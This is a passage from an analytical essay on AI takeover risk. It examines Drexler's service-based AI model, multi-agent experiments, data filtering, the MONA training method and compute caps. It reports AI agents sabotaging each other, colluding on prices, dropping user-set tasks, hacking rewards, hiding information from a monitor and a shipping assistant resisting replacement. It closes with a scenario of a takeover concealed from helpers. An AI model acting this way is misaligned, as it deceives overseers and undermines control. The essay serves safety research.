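The shipping assistant described earlier resisted its replacement because its goal covered costs over the following years. A service that finishes its job this afternoon has no use for money, extra computers or protection from being switched off tomorrow. Drexler argues further that pursuing instrumental goals would make a bounded service worse at its job, because the service would spend time and resources on something other than the result.

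Drexler argues that a highly rational AI system need not try to steer the future towards its favourite outcome, although a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern may seem to imply that it would. Under the theorem, an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of rationality acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. But these conditions, he says, are very easy to meet. An agent that acts only once cannot make inconsistent choices, and neither can one that values all outcomes equally. A translation service can meet them without having any preference about what happens after the translation.

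A bounded task is not enough by itself, however, as an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrates. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same Python program into a different language, without knowing about the others. The task had a clear end, but all the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes and disguised their own code as another agent's.

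Within a four-hour session, the agents were pursuing an instrumental goal, protecting their work from interference. They could do so because they controlled accounts and processes on a shared machine. A service that could only receive the Python code and return the translated code would have had no way to fight. The argument from bounded tasks therefore holds only if a service is limited in what it can do as well as in what it has to deliver.

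Separating learning from use adds to the protection. Developers can test the exact version they will release, and a fixed version that keeps no record of its work cannot build up a plan over months. Services also work against one another in Drexler's model. Several might propose designs while others looked for faults in them, and some would play the attacker in security exercises. A dangerous proposal would have to get past systems trained to find such problems.

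Proposers and critics could defeat this arrangement by colluding. Drexler considers collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems fragile and easy to disrupt. Collusion becomes difficult if the systems differ in their knowledge, abilities and roles, compete with one another, and keep no memory of earlier interactions. A service that works as a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt its behaviour to another's purpose. Suppose a harmful design has to pass ten reviewers, each with a 20 percent chance of reporting it. The design gets past all ten about 11 percent of the time if they decide independently (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11), but 80 percent of the time if they are copies that always reach the same verdict.

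Drexler acknowledges that CAIS carries risks, including criminals with better tools, disruptive and addictive products, and dangerous agents that people build with the help of services. He also expects organisations to pursue money and influence eagerly even if the services they use do not. But he claims that CAIS makes AI systems with their own ambitions optional, so the main question becomes what people choose to do with AI.

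### Whether the collection is an agent

If a company's services together find a target, design a drug, test it and sell it, the collection seems to pursue a goal. An agent doesn't have to be a single program by definition. Someone could therefore object that CAIS still produces a general agent, made up of many systems instead of one.

Drexler's reply is that a group of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. Suppose three services rank molecules A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function fits these majority preferences, because it would need:

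U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)

He adds that a client can consult one service and then ask a competing service for a second opinion. This is one of the model's main safeguards, and treating the collection as a single agent rules it out by assumption.

This reply shows only that a collection of services does not have to be an agent, so a particular collection could still be one. If the company installs a program that ranks molecules by expected profit and makes every choice accordingly, the inconsistency disappears, and the collection has an objective that it pursues for as long as the program runs. Human organisations work in a similar way. A tobacco company can pursue profit for a century even if its employees disagree about almost everything else.

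Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a complete general agent. He also takes seriously the possibility that one could emerge unintentionally, and says that the conditions for preventing this need further study. It might happen through selection. Suppose a company tries ten arrangements of its services every year and keeps the most profitable one. An arrangement that managers find hard to replace, perhaps because it stores its records in a form that no other system can read, is more likely to last. After many years the company might have a collection of services that is very hard to replace, although none of them has the goal of preventing replacement.

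A collection of AI systems can also fail badly without acting as a single agent. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents with no way to coordinate had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with requests, checking up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Drexler expected such harmful interactions to be routine, and thought researchers would learn from small failures before large ones occurred.

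### Integrated systems and shared models

Dividing a task among services can lead to worse decisions, because each service sees only part of the problem. Anthropic measured this with decisions about hiring, investment and similar matters. Four agents received overlapping facts that favoured the wrong option, and each also had unique facts that supported the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with between 17 and 36 percent for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A well-informed single system might similarly notice a drug's danger that a collection of services might miss, if detecting it required combining a chemist's observation with a doctor's.

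In other work, dividing the task reduces performance only a little. Anthropic compared a team of 45 agents that looked for security flaws in 15 software projects with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the team used about four times as much computation and could look in more places. In the code that both searched, the two methods performed about equally well relative to the computation they used. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so using both methods found more flaws than using either alone.

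The same research gives some support to using services. Agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have more trouble cooperating as equals over a long period. Drexler argues more broadly that today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations, which divide knowledge and labour, and that a single system would need the same divisions inside it, where people could not see them.

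AI development since 2019 raises a different difficulty. In his January 2019 report, Drexler expected that developers would, or easily could, build services such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design as largely separate systems. A month later, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. Since then, developers have mostly trained large general models, called foundation models, and adapted them to particular tasks.

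The economics are simple. Let s be the cost of training a separate system for one task, F the cost of a foundation model, and a the cost of adapting it to one task. For n tasks, the foundation model is cheaper if:

F + n × a < n × s

Training a foundation model for F and adapting it to n tasks for a each is cheaper than building n specialised systems for s each if n > F / (s − a). With F at $1 billion, s at $10 million and a at $100,000, the foundation model is cheaper for more than 101 tasks, and an economy has far more than that. Small specialised systems can still be cheaper to run, so a company may shrink a model after adapting it. Even then, most services would derive from a few general models.

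This undermines the prediction about separate training more than it undermines the model itself. The translation service could already have unlimited knowledge of the world, and its safety came from its limited role. A foundation model can fill such a role too if developers adapt it for one task, give it one document and accept only a translation in return. Its general ability makes it easier to specialise. But the same model can also act as a general agent with only a different prompt and a scaffold, so moving from a collection of services to an agent takes much less work than building the agent from narrow parts would.

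Shared origins also weaken the argument against collusion. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model independently named a piece of their work "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated game where agents could cooperate or betray one another, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment. Systems that think so alike can coordinate without negotiating, because each can predict what the others will do.

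A pricing experiment tested collusion more directly. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each tasked with maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't exchange messages, they still colluded, using a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. The result doesn't refute Drexler's argument under the conditions he sets, because these agents remembered earlier rounds, which his reviewers would not, and each could profit from collusion. It does suggest that closing the private channel is far from enough to prevent collusion, since any public record can replace it.

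Copies do not always cooperate. The three programming agents sabotaged one another, though they often reached agreement in the end. With Mythos 5, the most cooperative model in that test, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several runs, the agents held a contest between their languages, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. This was better than sabotage, but it meant that the agents had decided among themselves which instructions to follow.

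Reviewers need to avoid colluding with other services and also notice their errors, because in a long chain of services each step builds on any undetected error from the one before. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the lying source by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the weakest models fell to 62 percent.

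### The agent teams of 2026

Large mathematical projects are a good test of CAIS because they divide naturally into small tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running on one general-purpose model wrote the proof in 11 days, using the programming language Lean.

Their early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped to build. Prove2Me organises a project into "missions", sets of things to prove that people and AI agents can work on at the same time. Each unit of work is a card containing one statement and, eventually, its proof. A graph connects the cards so that agents can see which statements are ready to prove.

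A card has almost everything Drexler asks of a service. The agent receives a statement, returns a proof and stops when Lean accepts it. Agents also reviewed one another's work. They usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned method after another pointed out a mistake in it. On the fourth, an agent checked another's estimate that a proof would take days and found that the proof depended on a theorem that was expected to take months.

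But the agents also wrote the intermediate statements, planned the route to the theorem and decided what to work on next. People supplied the one-line statement of the final theorem and occasional comments on priorities, such as asking for one famous result soon. After the platform marked a major theorem as proved on the fifth day, three agents noticed within 25 seconds of one another, and one wrote that it was "the milestone the whole day was about". An agent doing an isolated task would have had no reason to follow the progress of the whole project. The agents were pursuing a shared goal over several days, though people had given them that goal and it ended with the proof.

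*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second experiment, run without the platform, in which a team of one leader and 999 helper agents reproduced the proof without a researcher directing it. The agents received a shared database, a one-sentence sketch of the argument and a list of 60 statements that included the theorem. They used the database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They finished in 28.7 hours, producing a third as much output as the earlier run and a proof one-seventh as long.

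The two runs do not show which method of organising the work is better, because the second team also had a newer model, many more agents and 47 lemmas proved in the first run. But the second run suggests that capable agents can now divide a large project among themselves, a job that Prove2Me had made much easier for the first team. That counts against Drexler's expectation that developers would have little reason to use general agents, because giving a team of agents a goal and letting them organise the work is less trouble for people than designing the services in advance.

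The software around the team limited what it could do. Each agent worked in a closed environment without internet access, and a gateway carried its requests to the model, the database and the shared files. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect. These measures restricted the agents' affordances, and they would have been just as useful if the same agents had been working on a single undivided task.

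People played a larger role in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. They began by giving the agents a blueprint. The project map in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows 108 milestones. The average milestone was therefore a large project in itself, at about 400,000 lines.

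The blueprint could not settle everything beforehand. The work turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments that someone had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the team had to prove another way. This fits Barnett and Gillen's argument that difficult projects run into unforeseen obstacles. In a collection of strictly bounded services, a service that found such an obstacle would report it and stop, and a person or a coordinating program would then have to commission new work.

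Among the 2026 systems, LeanMarathon is closer to Drexler's model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four agents separate contracts to construct, audit, prove and repair a shared plan for a mathematical proof. A coordinating program first has agents check the plan for faults, then sends out the statements to prove, starting with those that depend on no others. The work must pass automatic checks at every round. The division of labour is part of the design, so an inspector can read it without asking the agents how they organised themselves.

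Short tasks can still add up to a long project. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns human-written code into instructions for a computer. The agents worked without active human intervention for nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost $20,000 in total, or about $10 each. Any one session looks like a bounded service. But the agents shared a body of code that carried results from one session to the next, and they pursued the same goal until they had a compiler that could build the Linux operating system.

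In most of these projects, the work was divided into bounded pieces, but general agents did them in pursuit of a common goal. The projects show that dividing labour can produce superhuman results, but they provide little evidence that collections of services without such agents can do the same, or that dividing the work makes the agents safe.

Mathematics is also a favorable case for the model because software can check the results. The first Fermat team proved about 29,500 theorems in 11 days, or 112 an hour, far too many for people to review. People could trust the result because Lean checked every proof and another program confirmed that the final statement was the right one. No software can check in the same way that a molecule is safe for patients. A company trying to develop drugs at this speed would have to rely on AI reviewers or slow down to wait for laboratory tests and reviews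 by its scientists.

### Inspecting an assembly of services

An inspector should start with the coordinator, the program that assigns the work, because a collection's lasting goal is most likely to be there. In the drug example, the coordinator could be a scheduler that only passes files from one service to the next, or an agent instructed to get a drug approved. The inspector can ask what the coordinator does when a step fails. A scheduler reports the failure and waits for a person, while an agent looks for another way to reach the goal. If the company calls the coordinator a service, the company should be able to say what result ends the coordinator's job.

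The right to create new tasks also needs a limit. Let r be the average number of further tasks that each task creates. If r is below one, a single request leads on average to this many tasks in total:

1 / (1 − r)

With r = 0.9 the total is 10, and with r = 0.99 it is 100. If r is above 1, the work can grow forever, even if every task takes only a minute. The whole request therefore needs a budget, which software outside the services should enforce. That software should also enforce limits on access, because a service might not follow a limit written in its prompt, but it cannot contact anyone without a network connection.

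Training records can reveal a goal that isn't visible in the system's architecture. Developers should score the molecule designer on the quality of its molecules and the critic on finding faults in them. If they instead trained both together and rewarded them when the company made money, they gave the pair a common objective, even if the system diagram shows two separate services. The inspector should also find out whether the company compares whole arrangements of services and keeps the most successful, since this selects for the same objective without further training.

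The channels between services also matter, and messages are only one of them. Agents in the 2026 projects coordinated through databases, code and notes, and the sellers in the price experiment needed only a public list. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI agents in one incident used exploits that other agents had shared on a message board. A critic meant to judge molecules independently should not be able to read the designer's notes, recognise which system designed the molecules, or see anything it wrote itself in earlier tasks.

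To test whether reviewers are independent, the inspector can plant faults and count how many get past all of them. If two reviewers each miss 100 of 1,000 planted faults and their errors are independent, about 10 faults should get past both. If 60 do, the second reviewer catches only 40 of the 100 that the first misses, and a third copy of the same model would probably help little. Reviewers built on different foundation models are likely to do better, although models trained on much the same text may still miss some of the same faults. The test measures shared mistakes more reliably than deliberate collusion, because colluding reviewers might recognise planted faults and report them.

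Finally, the inspector should watch the scientists, because the design depends on their choices. The company's records should show how long they took over each decision, what alternatives they saw and how often they rejected the recommendation. If they approve every list of molecules within a minute, the critics and the coordinator are choosing the drug. The inspector could then give the scientists a list containing a molecule with a known danger that the critics' report leaves out, and see whether anyone stops it before it reaches the laboratory.

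## Restricting what an agent knows, can do or can reach

Developers can also let an agent keep its goals and limit something else, such as its knowledge, its actions, how far ahead it learns to plan or its computing power. Suppose a company sells an agent that runs a chemistry laboratory. A customer asks for a stronger glue, and the agent chooses experiments and has a robot carry them out until it finds one. The agent has a goal, but the company says it is safe because it knows only chemistry and can only move the robot.

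### Narrow agents

Bengio and colleagues suggest training an agent on limited data or distilling it from a general model, which means training a smaller model to imitate the larger one's outputs in a single field. Developers can then limit the agent's actions to that field, such as driving a car or operating drug laboratory equipment. A guardrail like Scientist AI could also check each action.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run a laboratory robot. If the agent knows only chemistry, it is unlikely to think of a plan to deceive the laboratory's managers. An agent with broader knowledge might think of such a plan, but would have trouble carrying it out if it could only move the robot. The company could enforce this limit on actions with simple software that accepts only 12 commands, such as heating a flask to a temperature within a fixed range. The software would work however clever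 the agent was, but it could not distinguish making glue from making a poison if both took the same commands. The agent could also still influence the chemists who read its results.

Besides the risk of collusion, another difficulty is that some narrow tasks require broad knowledge. Aguirre notes that a fairly small AI system can drive a car somewhat reliably, but that driving as reliably as people need requires extensive knowledge of the real world. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road has to know that a child may follow it. He also warns that pushing an AI system very hard on one of his three properties tends to increase the other two, so a developer who keeps improving a narrow agent may make it more general.

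### Whether narrow skills need broad training

Training on limited data may fail to teach some skills. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrates this with artificial tasks in which small neural networks received strings of zeros and ones. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in a particular group of four positions was odd or even. In the hard task, it had to do the same for all 16 positions together.

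When the training included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one within two billion examples, usually in fewer than 200 million. When it included only the hard task, none of the 40 did. This is probably because a network that has worked out the four simple answers only has to combine four values instead of 16. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. It is unclear how many real skills resemble the hard task.

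If a narrow skill can only be learned through broad training, developers would have to train a broad model first and narrow it afterwards. One way to narrow it is pruning, which means deleting parts of the network. Michaud and colleagues took networks that had learned two unrelated hard tasks and deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping one of the tasks. A little retraining often brought back some of the other task as well, because the two had shared neurons. Pruning worked better after extra training with a penalty that shrank whole groups of connections towards zero unless the task being kept needed them. After that, the researchers could not recover the unwanted task at all.

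They also tried to specialise Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, in the programming language Python. Pruning the model and then retraining it on Python took less data than training a model of the same size from scratch or distilling one from a larger model. But deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed to matter least for Python, so the model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons, or none that this method could find. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so the models might still have known a good deal about other subjects.

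Michaud and colleagues suggest that the prospects for narrow AI depend on what general ability consists of. If a general model has learned many separate skills, developers could in principle transfer only the ones they want into a narrow system. If its ability instead comes from applying a single method of reasoning to everything, a narrow system might never be as good as a general one, even in its own field.

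### Removing one field of knowledge

Developers can also keep a model general but remove one dangerous field of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with knowledge related to biological weapons. To avoid handling dangerous information, they used WMDP-Bio, a public test of harmless knowledge from neighbouring subjects.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Before training, software searched every document for technical terms taken from about 24,000 biology papers. The strictest version of the filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the main training set. A milder version, used for part of the training data, sent these documents to a small classifier and removed only those it classified as dangerous. The filtering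 took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they rated each possible answer without seeing the others. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning (further training) the models on 305 million tokens of the missing biology, but the models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps. Other researchers had usually needed no more than a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers added after training.

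Circuit breaking, one of the best safeguards added after training, scrambles a finished model's internal signals when it deals with a dangerous subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to make it ineffective, while the filtered models learned no dangerous biology from the same articles. Such safeguards seem to hide knowledge without removing much of it.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip per hour. They think the right training text would be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

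Filtering seems to become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They used a classifier to mark individual medical tokens and replaced these with a placeholder. The largest model was then only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When they discarded whole documents instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but did not affect their knowledge of more distant subjects.

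Rathi and Radford also tested unlearning, in which developers try to remove knowledge from a finished model. The method they chose trains the model to produce noise in its internal signals when it reads medical text. At the largest model size, restoring the ability to predict medical text took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning. Even with filtering, the share of the original training needed to restore this ability fell as the models grew.

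*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, which trains the model to become worse at predicting medical text. A 1.03-billion-parameter model trained with filtering alone could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of them. With suppression added, this took 2.09 million tokens, about 21 times as many but only 0.01 percent of the number in the model's original training.

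These numbers are far smaller than the 305 million tokens that the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted, but *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical prose, while *Deep Ignorance* measured whether it answers questions correctly. A model might learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers from a hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, but probably not much medicine. A developer who says that knowledge is hard to restore should therefore explain which took so long to recover, the model's ability to predict text or its ability to answer questions correctly.

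Developers also filter the training data of models that are already narrow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left some viral genomes out of its training data. The study found that fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities. The paper also describes an alternative to filtering, in which training concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the network and developers delete that part before release. They can keep a complete copy for trusted users, but then they have to protect that copy.

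### Whether a missing field makes a model narrow

Most of these experiments removed knowledge of one field from a model that otherwise remained general. O'Brien and colleagues checked that their models still did well across 53 subjects, including law, history and philosophy. Such a model is less useful to someone trying to build a biological weapon, and if it tried to take over, it would have one fewer weapon available. But the shipping assistant described earlier needed no biology to deceive its managers, move to other computers and pay people to help.

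To make a takeover much harder, developers would have to remove the skills that these steps require, such as persuasion and hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language, which don't depend on particular facts. Persuasion is probably closer to a general tendency, because it appears in novels, advertisements, court speeches and ordinary emails. A filter that removed all of it would leave little human writing. Hacking involves more precise knowledge, but much of that knowledge is also useful for writing secure software.

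A model can learn something even from text that is rare in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from French phrases in a few of its English training documents. A filter meant to remove persuasion from training data would miss far more than a few phrases, so a model could still learn some persuasion from what remained.

An agent may also be able to look up what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave their models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well. Models with circuit breaking did not, but none of the defences worked when the researchers both provided the passages and fine-tuned the models. They had chosen questions that a layperson could easily answer from the passage, so the test shows that a filtered model can find a fact in a text, but not that it can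 carry out a difficult procedure after reading about it. Still, a laboratory agent with internet access isn't limited to what its developers taught it, so restricting its knowledge also requires restricting its access.

Removing a field is therefore a useful safeguard against misuse but a weak one against takeover. A system trained only on chemical structures and measurements, with no internet connection, would be much closer to the narrowness that the conjunctive claim requires. But the company would probably find it easier to build a good laboratory agent from a general language model, and it would then have to show how much of the model's other knowledge it had removed.

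### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Carlsmith lists caring about long-term outcomes among the conditions for seeking power, so developers could also try to shorten the period an agent cares about. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed a training method with a related aim, *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). It is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to get a high reward in a way its designers did not want.

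Reinforcement learning, or training with rewards, usually teaches an agent to maximise its total reward over a whole task:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step and r_T the reward for the last. An early action can therefore become more common only because it leads to a reward later, even if nobody understands why it works. *MONA* trains each action on just two numbers:

reward for this step + overseer's approval

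The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In the simplest experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. The agent received 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each move. Suppose that pushing in one box takes 10 moves, and that blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both takes 25:

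intended solution: 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90

blocking the camera: 2 − 25 × 0.01 = 1.75

Agents that learned from the total reward blocked the camera with a box. Agents trained with *MONA* did not learn to do this, because it brought no immediate reward and no approval. When training looked a limited number of steps ahead, agents became more likely to block the camera as that number grew.

In two other experiments, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received rewards for correct tests and for a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which almost guaranteed a high score. Its programs often failed better tests that the researchers had withheld. The model trained with *MONA* got lower scores during training but wrote better programs.

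In the last experiment, the model summarised invented loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from each summary alone whether to grant the loan. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one case, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but described the same finances with more doubt when the applicant was English. The monitor did not detect this, and the decisions changed when the researchers changed only the nationalities. With *MONA*, the decisions did not depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

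The main drawback of *MONA* is that an agent trained with it will not learn good strategies that its overseers fail to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. *MONA* would probably not have taught AlphaGo to play it. The laboratory agent would similarly miss an experiment whose value no chemist could see. The researchers advised against using *MONA* for the systems of early 2025, because those systems were not yet dangerous enough to justify the loss.

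*MONA* also does not prevent some kinds of reward hacking. A model writing a program could copy in the expected answer to each test, because that takes only one step. Approval also has to come from a prediction. When the researchers based it on what a fixed copy of the model actually decided about the loan, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Most importantly, *MONA* only stops this stage of training from rewarding long schemes. A model might already have learned long-term planning from human writing or earlier training, so using *MONA* does not show that an agent has a short horizon. The experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for days.

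### Grades of Tool AI and caps on computing power

The remaining option is to limit capability itself. Aguirre proposes grading AI systems by how many of his three properties they have in a strong form. The least worrying tools have only one. His examples are a program that bids at auctions (autonomy), a small language model (generality) and AlphaGo (capability). Tools with two are more useful but riskier.

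| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| RT-2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
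| RT-4 | Above a cap on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The prohibition would last until countries agreed to lift the cap.

Aguirre calls a system strong in autonomy if it can carry out complex, multi-step tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A model that only needs a scaffold to become an agent already counts. Strong generality includes a significant ability to learn new tasks. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best, or across many tasks if it is general. By these definitions, the leading agents of late 2026 would probably be in RT-3.

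The laboratory agent would be in RT-2 if it was as good as an expert chemist and knew only chemistry, but in RT-3 if it was a general model instructed to discuss only chemistry. The count also doesn't reflect which field a narrow system covers. Aguirre recognises this problem and says that an expert virology system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The same could apply to an expert chemistry system that controls a laboratory.

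RT-4 depends on computing power because that is easier to measure than intelligence. The example caps are 10^27 arithmetic operations for training and 10^20 per second for running a system. Training at 10^20 operations per second would reach the first cap in about four months. Aguirre would count all the computing power that goes into a model. A distilled model's total would include the training of the larger model it imitates, so a developer could not get below the cap by distilling.

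When Aguirre published the proposal in March 2025, the training cap was higher than the amount of computation used to train any existing AI system. If the largest model of early 2025 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the largest training run quadrupled every year, a model would have reached the cap by early 2026. Leading developers rarely publish how much computation they use for training, so outsiders have to estimate which models of 2026 exceed the cap.

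The cap on running speed is less restrictive. By Aguirre's figures, 10^18 operations per second takes about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the cap corresponds to about 100,000 of them. If each agent in a team of 1,000, like the one that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, had eight such chips, the team would use only 8 percent of the permitted speed. The cap would rule out extremely large or fast systems but allow teams that can already do months of expert work in days.

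Better algorithms weaken both caps, because developers learn to get the same performance from fewer operations. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing power needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 every year. If the same were true of leading AI systems, keeping their capability at its original limit would require lowering the training cap to this level after t years:

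10^27 / 2.5^t

The cap would be 4 × 10^26 operations after one year, 6.4 × 10^25 after three, and about 10^25 after five, the level at which the proposal only requires developers to report their training. By December 2026, a model trained with 10^27 operations would be as capable as one that took about 5 × 10^27 in March 2025. Aguirre accepts that a cap might not stay useful for long at that rate, and suggests letting an international agency lower it.

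Computing power is also a poor measure of what a narrow system can do. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a 100,000th of the computing power of GPT-4, a general language model from 2023, yet is far better than people at its task. A narrow agent equally good at hacking might be far below any cap that allowed useful general models. The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence, and Aguirre doubts they would prevent AGI unless they were quite low.

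### Measuring a restriction

The company selling the laboratory agent claims that the agent knows only chemistry. To check this, testers should mostly ask about other things, especially persuasion, computer security and the agent's own situation. They should avoid relying on multiple-choice questions, because a model can do well on them without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25. Testing an unrestricted model of the same size also helps, because if both models fail a question, the restriction may not be the reason.

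The testers should then try to restore the missing knowledge, first by giving the agent documents and search tools and then by fine-tuning it. They should plot how well it answers questions after fine-tuning on 100,000, a million and 100 million tokens, with the cost of each. If $100 of fine-tuning turns the agent into a competent hacker, its missing knowledge would do little to stop a determined user. The testers need to repeat this with every new version, because the cost of recovery changed with scale in the experiments with different model sizes.

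The loan experiment is a good model for testing a limit on planning. Testers can change a detail that should not affect a decision and see whether the decision changes. In the laboratory, they could tell the agent in half of the trials that a chemist will replace it next week. If it then orders more supplies or leaves out bad results, it is planning past the end of its task. Testers should also read the training records, because approval based on later results could have taught the agent to plan this way.

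Limits on what an agent can do allow the strongest evidence. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, asks for a guarantee made up of a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Testing can supply such a number. If the software blocks all of n randomly chosen forbidden commands, the testers can be 95 percent confident that it would let through fewer than about 3/n of all forbidden commands. Showing a failure rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million test commands.

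But an agent looking for a gap would not choose its commands at random, and it might find the one combination in a billion that the software handles wrongly. A mathematical proof that the software never passes on a forbidden command would cover every combination. Aguirre notes that such proofs are already possible for short programs and simple properties, and a program that accepts 12 commands is short enough for such a proof. The proof would not cover a loose network cable, a flaw in the robot's own software or a chemist who agrees to carry out an experiment by hand, so the testers would still have to examine the laboratory.

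## Losing control when one property is missing

Even if tests show that a system lacks one of the three properties, it might still be able to take over, which would disprove the claim that takeover requires all three. A counterexample must describe a system that lacks one of the properties and an outcome that is actually a takeover. Many proposed counterexamples meet only one of these conditions. Either the system has more of the property than it seems to, or people lose control without any AI system taking it.

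### Strategic skills without generality

An AI system could be bad at most tasks and still take over if it were good at getting people to do them. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online post, makes this argument about "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of people at strategic action in the real world. Outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen have this kind of skill, which includes predicting how people will behave, persuading them, building coalitions, and gathering resources over several years while adapting to events. Such an agent would not need to know how to solve a Rubik's cube, because it could pay or persuade someone to do it.

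Relying on helpers makes secrecy harder. If an agent needs 50 helpers, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 8 percent (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that trying to persuade someone can reveal part of a plan, but they suggest that an AI system could build trust first, or hide its influence with the methods of spies and criminals. If it gave each of the 50 helpers a harmless-looking job, and this cut each one's chance of reporting it to one in 1,000, the chance that nobody reports it would rise to about 95 percent.

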